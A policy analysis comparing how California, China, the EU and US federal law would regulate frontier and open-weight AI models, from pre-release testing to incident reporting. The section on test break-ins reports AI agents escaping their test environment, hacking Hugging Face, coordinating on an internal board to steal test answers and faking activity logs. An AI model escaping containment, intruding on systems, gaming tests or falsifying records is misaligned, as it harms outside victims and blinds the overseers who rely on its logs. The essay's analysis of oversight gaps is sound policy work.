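Before release, the Californian company has to run the tests it promised in its framework. It could also offer the model to federal testers, who are better equipped to judge whether the model can break into a network. The Shanghai company needs only the content test, and only if it is preparing a chatbot.

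### When customers arrive

Chinese rules become stricter than American ones when a company launches a public chatbot. A company in Shanghai must file documents, provide test accounts and wait for two levels of government to review its filing. A company in California must publish a transparency report but can launch the chatbot the same day, unless federal officials ask it to wait, as they asked OpenAI in June.

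When a developer sells access to businesses, a single customer is enough to trigger California's transparency report requirement. In China, whether the developer must file depends on what those customers do with the model. A steelmaker that uses it to summarise maintenance logs isn't offering anything to the public, so the developer may never have to file.

A Shanghai company that wants app makers as customers will probably file anyway, so that those customers can use the lighter registration procedure. A company that sells only to factories and banks might not file, and hundreds of companies could be using its model internally for important work before the CAC has seen it.

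### The break-ins during tests

In late July 2026, two models that OpenAI was testing internally escaped their test environment, reached the open internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar cases within days, as Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*. The Indian Express reported a similar case at Google in September. All of these models were being tested, so no customer had asked for an attack.

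The OpenAI case is the best documented. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site drawing on an investigation by the nonprofit METR, reports that about 1,200 of OpenAI's agents found a message board that other agents had set up inside the company's systems, and that 700 joined the attack. They were essentially trying to steal the answers to a cybersecurity test. Some also faked parts of their activity logs.

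California's SB 53 already applied to OpenAI, but the company did not have to report the break-in. Jonathan Snow of the Office of Emergency Services told a hearing on August 10 that the break-in "did not meet the threshold". Nobody was hurt, and most of the law's incident categories require death or injury.

The faked logs come closest to an exception, because deception can count without injury if no test was designed to provoke it. A cybersecurity test is designed to provoke hacking, not the falsification of records, so a stricter official could have argued that this condition was met. The company is the first to judge whether the deception materially increased catastrophic risk, because it decides whether to send a report.

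Legislators chose this narrow definition. The committee's analysis lists a change that limited certain kinds of incident to those that result in harm, so an earlier version of the bill might have covered the break-ins. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that Scott Wiener, who wrote both SB 53 and the vetoed SB 1047, thinks Newsom should have accepted the original.

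OpenAI had opposed SB 53, but in August it asked California to strengthen it. OpenAI wants developers to monitor models in training and evaluation for conduct that could get past another party's security and compromise that party's confidential information. The word "could" is useful because it would include near misses, but the reference to confidential information is too narrow. A model that shut down a hospital's booking system without reading any records might not be covered.

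The generative AI measures would not cover a similar break-in from a laboratory in Shanghai, because the laboratory would not yet be offering a service. China's Cybersecurity Law would apply, since it prohibits network intrusions and requires network operators to report security incidents. But a report on a damaged network would not have to explain why the model attacked it or whether the developer still plans to launch the model. TC260 published guidelines for grading and responding to AI security incidents in September 2025, according to AI Safety in China, but companies don't have to follow them.

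No federal AI rule required a report either. American computer crime law punishes people who intentionally enter a system without permission, and a developer could argue that nobody intended the intrusion. The six signatories of the White House Accord have since committed to controls against unintended hacking, but the accord isn't binding.

The European Union's Code of Practice would fit better, at least on paper. It sets a five-day deadline for reporting a serious cybersecurity breach, as CSIS notes, and the deadline applies even if no one is injured. But the EU's AI Act excludes models that are still in research, so lawyers could dispute whether the Act covers a break-in during a test.

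OpenAI deserves credit for disclosing its case voluntarily, but a victim outside the company could also have made it public. If agents faked logs and stayed inside the company's systems, outsiders would learn of it only from the company or a whistleblower.

### After the weights are public

Suppose both companies now publish their models for download. Anyone with the hardware can run the models outside the developer's app or interface and adapt them, as Stanford HAI, a research institute, points out. The CAC can still act against a Chinese website that offers the Shanghai model to the public. But the CAC can't inspect a private copy on a server in Rotterdam, and neither it nor the developer can force the copy's owner to install a safer version.

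The filing process may still affect the copy, because any training the company did to pass the content test is carried over in the weights. But a new owner can undo that training by training the model further. For this reason, *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a report on open-weight AI, argues that developers should open a model only when there is credible evidence that they can mitigate the risks. This puts the burden of proof on the developer before release, while it can still decide to keep the model closed.

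California doesn't impose that burden. Under its law, a company can release the weights even if the risk summary in its transparency report is alarming, unless the company's own framework forbids it.

Hardware is a more practical obstacle. The most capable open models can need millions of dollars' worth of equipment to run at full capacity, according to *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (Webster, 2026). Most people who want that much computing power have to rent it, so a rule for cloud companies could affect users whom a rule for chatbots misses. It would do less about small models that run on a laptop.

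### How Beijing weighs openness

In a July 2026 speech to the World AI Conference in Shanghai, Xi Jinping called for encouraging open source and for better measures against loss of control. Webster, a China scholar at Stanford, reads this as a tension the government hasn't resolved. He is confident that Beijing could stop Chinese companies from publishing weights. It allowed the release of DeepSeek V4, GLM 5.2 and Kimi K3, so officials presumably found the risk acceptable.

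Chinese officials have strong reasons to like open models. Cheung and Wang (2026), in *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models*, report that DeepSeek's founder told investors in May that China has only 5% of America's computing power. Publishing weights lets developers elsewhere improve Chinese models for free, and lets Chinese chipmakers tune their hardware to them. Chinese ministries, banks and the military can also run an open model offline on classified data, without a foreign supplier who could cut them off.

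Open models also matter for China's influence abroad. Xinhua's *China's AI models bring innovation, opportunities, not threats* (2026) puts total downloads of Chinese open models at more than 10 billion and presents the models as a help to developing countries. The law professor Zhang Huibin, quoted by Cheung and Wang, is more candid about what China gains, arguing that countries which adopt the models will "naturally accept" the technical standards and norms that come with them.

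Other Chinese scholars want limits. Huang Li proposes a ban on publishing weights that could help someone make biological or chemical weapons or find flaws in computer systems. At a roundtable of the Supreme People's Court in May, Chen Bing of Nankai University proposed three levels of control:

- Basic, general-purpose technology would go through a filing.
- Frontier technology would need a security assessment and face real export controls.
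- Core technology for national security would normally stay closed.

The example model would probably belong on the second level. The commerce ministry's October proposal is much milder than Chen's, because it would license new open models automatically, without requiring a safety assessment first.

Chinese officials may think they have time to act. Webster suggests that they expect American companies to run into new dangers first, which would give Beijing a chance to block a Chinese release. The summer's break-ins fit that expectation, since the American cases came first. By September, TC260 was describing models that break out of tests.

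But the warning time is short. In July, the UK's AI Security Institute estimated that the best open models were four to seven months behind the best closed ones in hacking (cited in Hedlin, 2026, *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*). If an American company takes eight months to discover what its model can do, a Chinese model with the same ability may already be public. *Can China Keep Its AI Open?* (2026), from the American think tank CNAS, adds that officials can't yet measure dangerous capabilities reliably, so some of their judgements may be wrong.

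An engineer at the Chinese developer Zhipu reassured Cheung and Wang on different grounds, saying that few people have the computing power to threaten China with a large open model, and that the United States, which does, already has better ones. This may be true of China's own security, but it applies much less to a hospital in Brazil, because attacking a hospital takes far fewer resources than threatening a major power.

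### The case for regulating models and developers

People who want rules for models or their developers argue that some dangers appear before release and then spread to every product. The break-ins are the best evidence that dangers can appear before release. They involved no app, customer or "use" in the ordinary sense, so a rule for services would have applied to nobody. Schwab and colleagues' point about inherited capabilities supports the claim that dangers spread. If a thousand companies build on a model that can write malware, it makes little sense to expect each of them to discover this separately.

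*Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report on SB 53 (Singer, Bateman, Chen and colleagues, 2026), gives another reason to require disclosure. Governments may entrench bad rules if they act too early and leave the public exposed if they wait. Developers have most of the evidence needed to decide when and how to regulate, so requiring them to disclose it is useful even before anyone knows what the final rules should be.

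OpenAI's change of position also provides some evidence, because the company is asking for duties that would apply to itself. Its motives may be mixed, since its competitors would have the same duties.

Although most harm may depend on who uses a model and for what, the user in the worst cases is an attacker who will ignore any duty the law imposes. When a company publishes weights that could help somebody make a nerve agent, its decision to publish may be the last one made by a law-abiding person.

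### The case for regulating services and uses

Webster gives the clearest version of the argument from context, though he applies it to Chinese policy and not to the choice between regulating models and regulating uses. When Anthropic announced that its new model, Mythos, had found alarming flaws in software, it also had skilled security experts and enormous computing resources. An attacker would need comparable skill and resources, as well as a motive. A model's test score alone can therefore exaggerate the danger it poses in most people's hands.

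Context matters even more for everyday harms. A hospital can require a doctor to check every scan, and a landlord can decide not to rank applicants with AI, but the model's developer can do neither. Rules on how AI is used put the duty on those who can prevent the harm.

They also do not apply to research, and neither do China's measures on generative AI. Some American companies want similar freedom for open models. In a joint letter cited by Xinhua, Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and others urged policymakers not to restrict these models, arguing that they strengthen competition. Supporters of developer rules can answer that a threshold of 10²⁶ operations exempts nearly every university, but the exemption doesn't help researchers who need another developer's large model to be open.

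Supporters of regulating use have a good answer to the break-ins, which is that running a test is also a use. The companies gave their agents tools and a goal, and didn't contain them properly. Anthropic says that in its cases, a misconfiguration had connected the models to the internet while their instructions described a simulation. A rule about how anyone may run hacking agents would have covered these tests. It would also cover a small security firm that made the same mistake with a downloaded model, whereas SB 53 would not.

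This answer is convincing against compute thresholds, but a rule for tests would have to apply inside the laboratory, long before there is a service, so it would remove some of the freedom that made rules for uses attractive. Such a rule is also hard to distinguish from regulating the developer's conduct.

Liability law could avoid the choice by dividing responsibility after harm occurs. ChinaFile's *Are There Any Good Ideas for AI Governance?* compares three draft AI laws by Chinese scholars. The draft from the China University of Political Science and Law would make a foundation model's provider fully liable alongside downstream companies if the provider knew or should have known about misuse. The Chinese Academy of Social Sciences draft would require providers to prove that they weren't at fault. The Nanjing University draft would divide liability among developers, providers, deployers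 and users according to their fault, control and contribution to the harm.

Nanjing's approach most closely follows the idea that duties should fall on those who can prevent harm. It would work well for a biased hiring tool but badly for a catastrophe, because no company could pay for the damage and compensation would come too late. The first draft also exempts open-source models in some cases, which weakens the developer's incentive to be careful where its decision matters most.

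### What officials can check

A binding rule has little effect if nobody can tell whether a company is following it. California's SB 53 contains the most relevant binding rules for the example company, but the reports it requires go to an agency whose usual work is preparing for emergencies such as earthquakes and wildfires. The law gives that agency no way to test a model itself. Brookings praises the law's yearly updates and quarterly summaries as a "continuous feedback loop", but this works only if officials can recognise a weak assessment and ask the company about it.

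Singer and colleagues, who support the law, want California to build its capacity for evaluations and make sure serious incidents are reported to it. The office seems to be recruiting people who know the subject, since one of the report's writers now works there. It will also take reports from the public, which might help when a victim notices a problem before the developer does.

At the federal level, the NSA and CAISI have people who can test whether a model can hack, but they need the company's cooperation to get access to a closed one. Open models are easier to check because officials can download them. Webster cites a joint analysis by the American and British governments, which found that Chinese models were well behind the best American ones at hacking. It also found that the safeguards on Kimi K3, a Chinese model, didn't stop the model from attempting to develop exploits. The two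 governments could test Kimi K3 more freely than California officials can test a closed model made in San Francisco.

China has the legal power to regulate AI services and the technical skill to test models, but uses them separately. AI Safety in China reports that a major state-linked think tank tested coding models in 2025 and found that most had insufficient safeguards against misuse for hacking. Such results don't affect whether a service gets a filing number, so the researchers can only publish what they find.

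Outsiders can see little of the testing that does take place. According to China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026), the research firm SemiAnalysis found published safety results for 31 of the 857 models that nine leading Chinese companies had released since 2021. Only nine models had published results by launch. The companies may have tested many more in private, and those with public chatbots had to give the CAC the results of their content tests. Some of the 857 are probably minor versions. Even so, a foreign business that downloads a Chinese model usually has no safety results from its developer.

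California's incident reports are confidential too, but the attorney general or the Office of Emergency Services may share them with the federal government, as Davis Wright Tremaine notes. If the example company reported that its model had deceived the company's staff, the office could send the report to CAISI, which has the expertise to investigate if the company cooperates.
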